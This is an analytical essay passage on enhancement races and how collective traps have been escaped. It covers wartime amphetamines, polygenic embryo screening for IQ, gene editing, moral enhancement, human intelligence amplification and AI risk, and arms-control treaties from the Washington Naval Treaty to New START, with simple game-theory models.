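Amphetamines are more useful to people who have to stay awake, and armies adopted them quickly. Between April and July 1940, during the invasion of western Europe, the German army and air force received more than 35 million methamphetamine tablets, mostly of the brand Pervitin. British investigators found these tablets on captured German airmen and began their own tests. By a common estimate, British forces received 72 million tablets of Benzedrine, a milder amphetamine, during the war.

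The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 2011 that British and American researchers had little evidence that amphetamine relieved fatigue better than caffeine, and that commanders valued it largely because it made men feel confident and aggressive. Belief in the drug may therefore have helped it spread among armies, as it has among students.

Germany cut back on methamphetamine during the war without any agreement with its enemies. Doctors reported exhaustion and dependence among soldiers, and the government put the drug under strict controls in 1941, although military use continued. Unlike a rifle, a drug that wears out the soldiers who take it gives an army its own reason to limit use. In the adoption game, the cost *c* rises with every extra day of use, while the gain *g* lasts only as long as the battle.

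### What armed forces plan and what they fear

Modern forces still use stimulants. The United States Air Force has allowed pilots to take amphetamine on long missions, and Britain's Ministry of Defence bought about 24,000 modafinil tablets between 1998 and 2004. Most other forms of military enhancement are still being researched or are only predictions.

| Enhancement | Status |
|---|---|
| Stimulants against fatigue | in use since the Second World War |
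| Powered armour | American special forces worked on a suit called TALOS from 2013 to 2019 but did not produce one fit for combat |
| Electrical stimulation of nerves to speed up learning | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding studies in about 2017 |
| Brain–computer links without surgery | DARPA chose six research teams in 2019 |
| Artificial eyes, direct brain links and light-controlled muscles for healthy soldiers | a US Army study group predicted these by 2050 in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019), which is a forecast and not a plan to build them |
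| Biologically enhanced Chinese soldiers | the American intelligence director John Ratcliffe alleged in 2020 that China had tested people for this, but published no evidence |

British and German defence planners argued in *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021) that national interest, more than any ethical argument, may finally decide whether countries use such technologies, because those that hold back could lose security and influence to those that don't. They were describing a race that forces adoption, though most of the technologies do not exist yet. The joint study does not represent either government's policy. In 2024, NATO's defence ministers adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement that commits members to lawful and responsible use and to watching what potential adversaries do.

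For now, governments seem to fear enhanced soldiers more than the military advantage justifies. None of these projects has produced soldiers who outperform ordinary, well-equipped ones, and a cheap drone can help an infantry unit more than a small improvement in its members' attention. But governments, like students, can race because of a false belief, as the United States did when it overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s. A pill or a training method is also much easier to hide than a missile, so a government that wrongly suspects a rival of having an enhancement programme may never discover its mistake.

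If an enhancement did prove decisive, soldiers would have less choice about using it than athletes do. Refusing EPO may end a cyclist's career, but a soldier who refuses an enhancement may be disobeying an order. American law requires the military to get soldiers' informed consent before giving them an unapproved drug, but the president can waive that requirement.

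## Raising human intelligence: would it start a race or help to end one?

No drug makes a healthy person much more intelligent, but some researchers hope to do it by other means. Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means enhancing people to greatly increase their problem-solving ability. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works to promote it, writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* of gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. The average IQ is set at 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Gains that large could start a race between families or states, but they could also help people find a way out of existing races.

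### Choosing among embryos

Embryo screening is the only method on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic usually transfers one at a time. Companies read the embryos' DNA and add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait or the risk of a disease. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid Health predicts only health risks, Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. The companies say that they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have been born. Screening costs up to $50,000 on top of IVF. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025)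 gives Nucleus's price as $8,999 for up to 20 embryos.

Nucleus projects an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who didn't screen would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the advantage over an average embryo at about 7.2 points.

The expected gain is *E*ₙ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos and *E*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. Nucleus's figures imply a σ of about 4.65 points.

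| Embryos to choose from | *E*ₙ | Expected gain over an average embryo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.1 points |

The last two rows would need in vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells. Scientists have bred mice this way but not people. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technique a priority because the number of embryos limits what selection can do. Even selecting from a thousand embryos would yield only half of the 30 points that Benson-Tilsen has in mind, unless the scores also improved. They have been improving since 2016, when the best score could gain about 3 points from a choice of ten embryos, as Gwern calculated in *Embryo selection*.

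All these gains are estimates from models, and nobody has yet followed children selected this way to see how intelligent they become. When Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, the predictions explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. That leaves a lot to chance, upbringing and genes that the model misses. On these figures, a child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would turn out less able than a sibling from an average-scoring embryo about 30% of the time.

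Comparing siblings is the right test because polygenic scores can also pick up differences between families, such as richer parents or better schools, that don't exist between one couple's embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that these family effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, and its ethics committee wrote in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that clinics should not use it to select for nonmedical traits. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that an American advertising watchdog found Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its screening, including for IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

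*Want a tall, smart child?* predicts a gain of perhaps a few IQ points. This is closer to Nucleus's estimate than it seems, because many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. With four embryos, the company's figures imply a gain of 4.8 points.

### Editing embryos and connecting brains to computers

Gene editing could in theory give a child variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Intelligence is a much harder target, because thousands of variants each have a very small effect and each edit adds a risk of damage. Anomaly thinks that editing many genes at once may be quite a few years away.

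Most countries with relevant laws forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017), in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, counted more than 40 bans on germline changes, which later generations inherit. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies banned using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. China made it a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

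Several American start-ups began working towards embryo editing anyway. Preventive, which announced $30 million in funding in 2025, and Manhattan Genomics said they aimed to prevent inherited disease. The founders of another, Bootstrap Bio, were also interested in enhancement. None has shown that it can safely edit an embryo intended for pregnancy, let alone make a child more intelligent.

Brain implants have produced measured gains for people with disabilities, but none has raised a healthy person's general intelligence. By early 2026 Neuralink had implanted its device in about twenty people with severe paralysis, who used it to control computers. In 2024 researchers in California reported that an implant turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with about 97% accuracy. Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancement in 2018, when they used electrical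 stimulation to improve the memory scores of a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Their scores rose by about 35%, but many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so a healthy person might gain much less.

### Would parents be trapped?

Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Suppose two equally able children compete for a university place worth $100,000 to each family. If screening raised one child's IQ by 7.2 points, that child's chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 63%, a gain worth about $13,000. Screening costs about $9,000, so each couple is better off buying it whether or not the other does. If both buy it, each child's chance is 50% again, and each family is about $9,000 poorer.

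In the trap condition, *c* is 9 and *l* is 13 (in thousands of dollars), and *d* is zero. Screening is therefore a trap if its absolute benefit *b* is below 9. At a price of $50,000, no couple would buy it for rank alone. A lower price would make screening available to more people but could also start the race.

The absolute benefit could easily be large enough to prevent a trap. The economist Jay Zagorsky estimated in 2007 that each extra IQ point goes with at least $234 more income a year in the United States. For 7.2 points, that is about $1,700 a year, which a parent who discounts the future by 3% a year would value at about $20,000 when the child is born. There is no trap if just under half of the extra income comes from doing more useful work and the rest from beating others to good jobs. Nobody knows the actual split, and the link between IQ and income may partly have other causes.

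These figures apply to couples who need IVF anyway, and only about one in forty American births results from IVF. If screening gave every IVF baby 7.2 points, the average for all American babies would rise by less than 0.2. The trap would be much worse if couples who could conceive naturally felt they had to use IVF too, because *c* would then include tens of thousands of dollars and a physically gruelling treatment with its own risks.

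Parents could also race because they misunderstand the advertising. A couple who believed the gain was 14.3 points would think it raised their child's chance to about 75%, and would pay up to $25,000 for an advantage worth $13,000.

Public demand is limited so far. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a 2024 survey in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported screening for health conditions, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease. Attitudes could change quickly if parents saw the families of their children's classmates using screening, as happened with private tutoring in South Korea.

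It also matters who can afford the technology. Live Science (2026) notes that most Americans cannot. According to a reader's comment on *The practical guide to superbabies*, Herasight includes IQ only in its $50,000 version, not in its cheaper product. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't buy. If only rich families select, their children gain and the others fall behind in every contest for rank. This is unfair, but it is not a collective trap, because the users are better off.

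### Fear of a genetic gap between states

In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, the American writer Jamie Metzl says he thinks states could come into conflict over genetic enhancement. He imagines a country that has banned it while others go ahead. The country could accept a gradual decline, or it could lift its ban as talented citizens left and generals worried about enhanced enemies. It could also try to stop the others through persuasion, a treaty, sanctions or, in the end, force. Metzl adds that enforcing a ban at home might require a police state, since officials could rarely tell whether a traveller was enhanced without a record of the person's original genome. Embryo selection would be even harder to detect than editing, because the parents could have produced the selected child's genome by chance.

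In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Drexel warns that China could get ahead of the United States as AI makes genomes easier to read and edit. He points out that China's 2021 five-year plan aimed to "improve the quality of the birth population", that the Chinese genetics company BGI looked for the genetic basis of IQ, and that a Chinese laboratory put a human brain-development gene into monkeys. Drexel also notes that an official newspaper praised He Jiankui's experiment before the government imprisoned the scientist.

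This is good evidence of official interest in healthier births and of a willingness to do controversial research, but weak evidence of a national programme to raise intelligence. BGI planned to study about 2,000 very intelligent people, whereas later studies of related traits needed more than a million people to find many of the relevant variants. China also made implanting edited embryos a crime. The companies selling selection for IQ in 2026 are American, and a worried official in Beijing could make a similar list about the United States, including Nucleus's New York subway posters urging people to "have your best baby". Each government could mistake the other's private clinics or medical research for a state programme, and this could start a security dilemma.

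A genetic gap would also open very slowly. Suppose a government gave every child born from now on an extra 7.2 IQ points. After 30 years, only workers in their twenties would have them, and the average for people aged 20 to 65 would be about 1.6 points higher. A rival that started five years later would be only about 0.8 points behind. Gaps of this size have opened and closed before, since average test scores rose by two or three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. A country could watch the first enhanced children grow up before deciding and still make up most of the difference, whereas an army that waits five years to buy rifles may be defeated in the meantime.

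Much larger gains would be more worrying. A few hundred people far more able than anyone alive today might matter more to a country's science than the average ability of its population, and they could start work by about age 20. But rivals would still benefit from much of what these people discovered. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers.

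The adoption game can include these shared benefits. Let *s* be what each side gains from the other's use of the tool. If both adopt, each gets *b* + *s* − *c* − *d*. A side that then gives up the tool alone gets *s* − *l*. It receives *s* either way, so *s* doesn't affect its decision, but it does make shared adoption better. The trap condition becomes

*s* < *c* + *d* − *b* ≤ *l*

With *l* = 6 and *s* = 4, shared adoption is a trap only if its net harm, before counting the shared benefits, is more than 4 and no more than 6. If *s* is as large as *l*, there can be no trap. Discoveries in medicine or farming would probably make *s* large. Secret weapons research would leave *s* near zero, so a state that used its most gifted citizens mainly to design weapons could recreate the ordinary trap.

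### Is it easier to do harm than good?

The value of *s* can also be negative. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper, and again in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that it is generally easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few people ever have the chance to save as many lives at once. Science increases the power to harm as well as the power to help, and eventually a few malicious people could cause a catastrophe that nobody else could prevent or repair, much like Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability. Enhancing intelligence would make such a catastrophe possible sooner unless people also became more moral.

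A tool can be a trap even if it is good for its users. Suppose *b* exceeds *c* + *d* by 2 and *s* is −3. Each side gains 2 from its own use, so both keep the tool, but each loses 3 from the other's use and ends up at −1.

In his blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen starts from almost the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that harm takes so little understanding that people can often do it already, so extra intelligence mostly helps with the difficult tasks that do good. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, for example, but a successful operation takes a great deal of knowledge. Extra intelligence is especially helpful for tasks that allow only one attempt, because people must work out the answer in advance and can't learn from failure.

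A bell curve shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a harmful project needs someone with an IQ of at least 130, the defence against it needs someone with an IQ of at least 160, and everyone's IQ rises by 7 points.

| People per million | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the harm (IQ 130 or more) | 22,750 | 62,600 | 2.8 times |
| Able to design the defence (IQ 160 or more) | 32 | 205 | 6.5 times |

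The number of possible defenders grows faster, as Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests, but almost 40,000 more people per million become able to do the harm, and one malicious person may be enough. These figures assume a bell curve, which real scores may not follow so closely at the top. More intelligence therefore helps if one defence can protect everyone, as a vaccine can, but is dangerous if defenders must stop every attacker separately. Persson and Savulescu's argument is strongest for engineered diseases and other weapons that individuals could use, and weaker for problems such as cancer or clean energy, where no enemy is trying to undo the solution.

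### The reversal test

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed asking people who think that raising intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they must believe that the present level is at or near the best one, and should explain why. Otherwise, their objection may just be a preference for the status quo. Benson-Tilsen applies this test to the risk of extinction from AI, arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current level were the safest, so in this view raising intelligence would probably help.

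Some objections can supply the reasons that Bostrom and Ord's test requires. For example, Benson-Tilsen's second essay suggests that laws, schools and habits have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in intelligence in either direction could disrupt the institutions that control dangerous technology. This is a good argument for slow change. It is less convincing against embryo selection, whose effects would build up over several decades, than against an implant or drug that worked on adults within a year.

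Bostrom and Ord also imagined a poison in the water supply that would lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment that would raise it enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later, the poison disappears, and people will become more intelligent than before unless they prevent it. Someone who would not deliberately lower intelligence at that point cannot easily object to the higher level itself. But the case leaves out competition. Everyone in it changes together, so nobody gains an advantage, whereas families and states would adopt real enhancements at different times.

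### Do more intelligent groups cooperate better?

More intelligent people might also be better at getting out of traps. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in experiments published in 2019. They gave volunteers an intelligence test, split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group, and had each group's members play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. In each round, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

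The more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to nearly 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how players responded when their partner had cooperated.

Players earn more by cooperating in this game because each round is likely to be followed by another. The average match lasts four rounds, so two players who always cooperate can expect 192 units each. A player who defects from the start, and whose partner defects in every later round, can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. More intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing this, or at acting on it consistently. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. They also found that intelligence mattered most where players had to give up an immediate gain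 for a larger one later.

Garett Jones (2008) had earlier found a similar pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Universities differ in many other ways, so Proto and colleagues' experiment is better evidence.

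We can learn little about one-off games from evidence on repeated ones. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who understands the payoffs better has no more reason to cooperate, and may have less. A surprise attack that destroys the victim's ability to respond is close to a one-off game, as is a race whose winner gains permanent control. Trade talks and limits on weapons testing look more like repeated games, because governments meet again and can retaliate.

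There are other reasons to be cautious about applying laboratory results to states. Leaders already have highly intelligent advisers, and their failures to cooperate often come from domestic politics or from not knowing what a rival is doing. Students in a laboratory learn the result of each round immediately, but a government may take years to discover that a rival cheated.

In 2022 Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos reported that groups mixing more and less intelligent players cooperated more overall than groups separated by intelligence. The less intelligent players earned more in mixed groups and the more intelligent ones earned less, partly because less intelligent players made more mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Mixing therefore exposed the less intelligent players to fewer mistakes by others and the more intelligent players to more. If enhancement works this way, people without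 it would share some of the benefit, as long as the two groups kept dealing with each other.

### Making people more moral instead

Persson and Savulescu propose using drugs, genetic methods or other means to make people care more about others and be more willing to act fairly, a remedy they call moral enhancement. They support ordinary moral education but doubt that it can work fast enough.

The biological evidence for moral enhancement is thin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others in imagined emergencies. Whether that is a moral improvement depends on one's moral theory. A 2005 experiment found that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money, but a larger replication in 2020 found no such effect overall. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues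 found that oxytocin could make people favour their own group, which is unlikely to help end an arms race.

The philosopher John Harris objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong have lost an important freedom, and that better reasoning is the most promising way to make people behave better. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone with a strong sense of justice is no less free. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks this makes them less free. Their reply is convincing for a voluntary treatment. But they also suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most need it would be the least likely to take it. A government that could impose the treatment could also define loyalty to itself as a virtue.

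Coverage is another problem. If a treatment reached 99.9% of the world's people, eight million would still lack it, and Persson and Savulescu themselves argue that a handful of people may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Moral enhancement might do more to ease rivalries between states, but no state would want to go first. In the adoption game's prisoner's dilemma, restraint became the better choice only for a side that cared at least half as much about its rival as about itself. If both sides come to care more than that, neither arms, but if only one does, it ends up unarmed against an armed rival. So nobody would adopt moral enhancement even though it could make everyone better off, whereas in the usual enhancement race, everyone adopts something they would be better off without.

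### Would it speed up the race to build AI?

Benson-Tilsen believes that amplifying human intelligence would make a catastrophe from AI less likely, but his second essay collects reasons to think the opposite. One is that clever people would speed up AI research more than its regulation. Research is often held up by the need for difficult new ideas, whereas regulation is slow because officials have to understand a danger, negotiate and overcome lobbying. If researchers got far enough ahead, regulators might lose control altogether, as tax authorities do when evasion becomes too easy. AI safety research might not keep up either, because it is harder to divide among many people and depends more on patience and judgement.

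Governments might also hurry to build AI if rivals were enhancing their people and not sharing the method. AI companies might speed up too, for fear that enhanced people would replace or restrain them. Either fear could have an effect decades before any enhanced child grew up. For now, these fears probably add little to the existing pressure, since a government that expects powerful AI within a few years has little reason to worry about a rival's enhanced newborns.

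The essay also warns about making people more capable without making them wiser, and compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A reader made a related objection: millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Benson-Tilsen answered that he hadn't finished thinking this through, but expected to conclude that amplification would still be very valuable. In his first essay, he argues that researchers who can see further ahead should find it harder to ignore a danger that would kill them too, and that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. The first argument assumes that people ignore the danger because they don't understand it, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* understood it well enough to warn the public and still felt unable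 to slow down alone.

The delay is a more basic difficulty. Suppose the first highly enhanced children could begin to make important contributions 25 years from now, which is optimistic because the method does not exist yet. The table shows the probability that nobody would have built AI far more capable than people by then.

| Chance each year that somebody builds it | Chance that nobody has after 25 years |
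|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

An implant or drug for adults could work sooner, but nobody knows how to make one that produces a large gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested raising human intelligence as a main way out of those dangers, assuming people first find a way to delay AI, which they would have to do with the intelligence they have now.

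## What has ended or prevented such races

People have escaped some collective traps without becoming more intelligent. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players. Players already under contract could still go without, and the last to do so retired in 1997. No higher authority can impose such a rule on governments, but they have agreed to limit battleships, missiles and nerve gas. Some of these agreements held for decades. The Soviet Union, however, used the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as cover for a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

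### What a remedy can change

In the prisoner's dilemma of the adoption game, a side that adopts the tool alone gets 3 and the other gets −6. If both adopt, each gets −3, and if neither does, each gets 0. A remedy has to change these payoffs or make the two sides play more than once.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cost *c* rises by more than 3 | a tax, or a ban with penalties, such as the one on doping | abstaining is best whatever the other side does |
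| The gain *g* falls from 5 to 1 | batch auctions, which make a tiny lead in speed almost worthless | a stag hunt, so restraint holds if the sides trust each other |
| The loss *l* falls from 6 to 2 | a gas mask or a vaccine | chicken: each side would still like to be the only one with the tool |
| *g* falls to 1 and *l* falls to 2 | a defence good enough to make attacking pointless | abstaining is best whatever the other side does |
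| The damage *d* falls from 1 to 0 | a hotline that prevents accidental war | both still adopt, but each loses 2 instead of 3 |
| The game repeats | rivals who expect to face each other for decades | restraint can hold if both care enough about the future |

Raising *d* can also break the trap, since neither side will join the other in using a tool if doing so would leave it worse off than going without, but this relies on the threat of a worse disaster.

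### When the game repeats

Suppose the two sides play every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. Each abstains as long as the other does, but if the other ever adopts the tool, it adopts too and never goes back. A side that always abstains gets 0. A side that cheats gets 3 in the first year and −3 in every later year, which is worth

3 − 3(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 3 − 3δ/(1 − δ)

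This is no better than 0 when δ is at least 0.5, so two sides that put at least half as much weight on next year as on this one can keep to an agreement that neither would keep in a single round.

This calculation assumes that each side notices cheating immediately. If the other side takes *k* years to find out, the cheater gets 3 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and restraint holds only if

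δᵏ ≥ 0.5

| Years until the other side finds out | Smallest δ that keeps both sides honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, matters because it shortens this delay. It does not have to be perfect. If inspectors have the same chance *q* of catching a cheater each year, restraint holds when *q* is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With δ = 0.8, a 25% chance each year is enough.

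Permanent punishment is risky if inspectors make mistakes. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement is about as likely as not to collapse within 35 years even if nobody cheats. Milder punishments avoid this but deter less. The threat of future punishment cannot deter cheating that wins a war, because a conquered country cannot retaliate.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why governments so seldom limit their weapons, because a government that wants others to trust it can let inspectors in. In their model, if inspections had no side effects, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

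But inspectors also see things they were not sent to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may reveal how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack.

Sometimes no level of inspection can catch enough cheating without revealing secrets that make a surprise attack worthwhile. With δ = 0.8, inspectors need at least a 25% chance of catching a cheater each year. Suppose a surprise attack would leave the attacker 2 units worse off than peace if there were no inspections, but each percentage point of detection exposes secrets that make attacking worth 0.1 more. Attacking then becomes better than peace once detection rises above 20%, so any inspections that meet the 25% minimum would also make an attack worthwhile. If each point added only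 0.05, attacking would not be better than peace until detection passed 40%, and any level from 25% to 40% would meet both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had stopped its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also protected him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

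This convincingly explains why a country with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors. It is harder to know how often the problem has been decisive, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also cite the need for secrecy. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

### Battleships, germs and gas

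The main agreements differ in what they limited, who could check and what a cheater stood to gain.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who could check | What cheating could gain | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | size, guns and total tonnage of battleships | spies and newspapers | little, because a battleship took years to build | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
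| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | all biological weapons | nobody with a right to inspect | a secret arsenal of doubtful military use | still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| SALT I, 1972 | missile launchers | satellites | little, because silos are slow to build and easy to see | later agreements replaced it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | land-based missiles of intermediate range | satellites and inspectors | mobile missiles that could hit European capitals in minutes | the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
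| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | all chemical weapons | international inspectors | a weapon that works best on people without masks | still in force, but Syria used gas after joining |
| New START, 2010 | deployed long-range warheads and their launchers | satellites, and inspectors until 2020 | a few hundred warheads on top of thousands | expired in February 2026 |

At the Washington conference, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap dozens of ships and mostly stop building battleships for ten years. They needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote an American view that a battleship was "easy to count and difficult to hide". Small breaches of the weight limit could go unnoticed, but they mattered little.

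Limits on armies and air forces failed because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Checking compliance would have required intrusive inspections, like those Germany had to accept after the First World War. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have exposed what its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British military stocks were so low that France might have stopped relying on Britain for protection if it had found out.

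The naval limits worked until Japan no longer wanted them, but they also shifted competition to cruisers. The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many just under the size limit until a second treaty in 1930 capped those as well.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail without verification. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks and little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths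 on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

That was about 17 years after the signing. With a delay that long, restraint in the repeated game above would require δ to be at least 0.96. But the game fits this case poorly, because it assumes that a country suffers for lacking the weapon, and the United States lost little by giving up germ weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Negotiators later worked for years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheaters and could expose defence and commercial secrets, which are the two halves of Coe and Vaynman's problem.

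The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspected countries cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which reduces the risk that inspections will expose other secrets. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining.

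Countries probably agreed to ban chemical weapons largely because the weapons do little to help a modern army. Masks and suits protect trained soldiers, and gas can drift back over those who release it. The main powers in the Second World War had large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably because they expected retaliation in kind. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate.

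### Nuclear limits and the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union limited the weapons they could count by satellite. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each country to count the other's missile silos without its permission. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries went on to fit several to each missile, which increased the reward for striking first.

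The missiles banned by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty let inspectors watch the exit of a missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. This narrower inspection would miss some violations but was safe enough for both sides to accept.

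Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have used arms control to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, often in the same negotiation. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the two superpowers used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If they are right, we should be careful about treating the treaties as escapes from a trap. Some limits may have held because they favoured the countries that wrote them, and countries that had no part in writing them have reason to be wary.

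New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, about 30% below the limit in a 2002 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department still found no large breach of the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

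Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits informally for another year (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

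This is the strategy from the repeated game, without a treaty. The arrangement could last a while, because neither country gains much from a few hundred extra warheads and large increases would be hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding warheads to American submarines would take many months, although crews could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Without inspections or shared data, each country must estimate how many warheads the other's missiles carry, and planners tend to overestimate.

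China makes a replacement treaty harder to negotiate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites American estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and could reach 1,000 by 2030. The United States wants a new treaty to include China, but China has refused, arguing that the United States and Russia should cut first because each has more than 5,000 warheads. If the United States builds more weapons to match China and Russia together, Russia also loses its reason for restraint.

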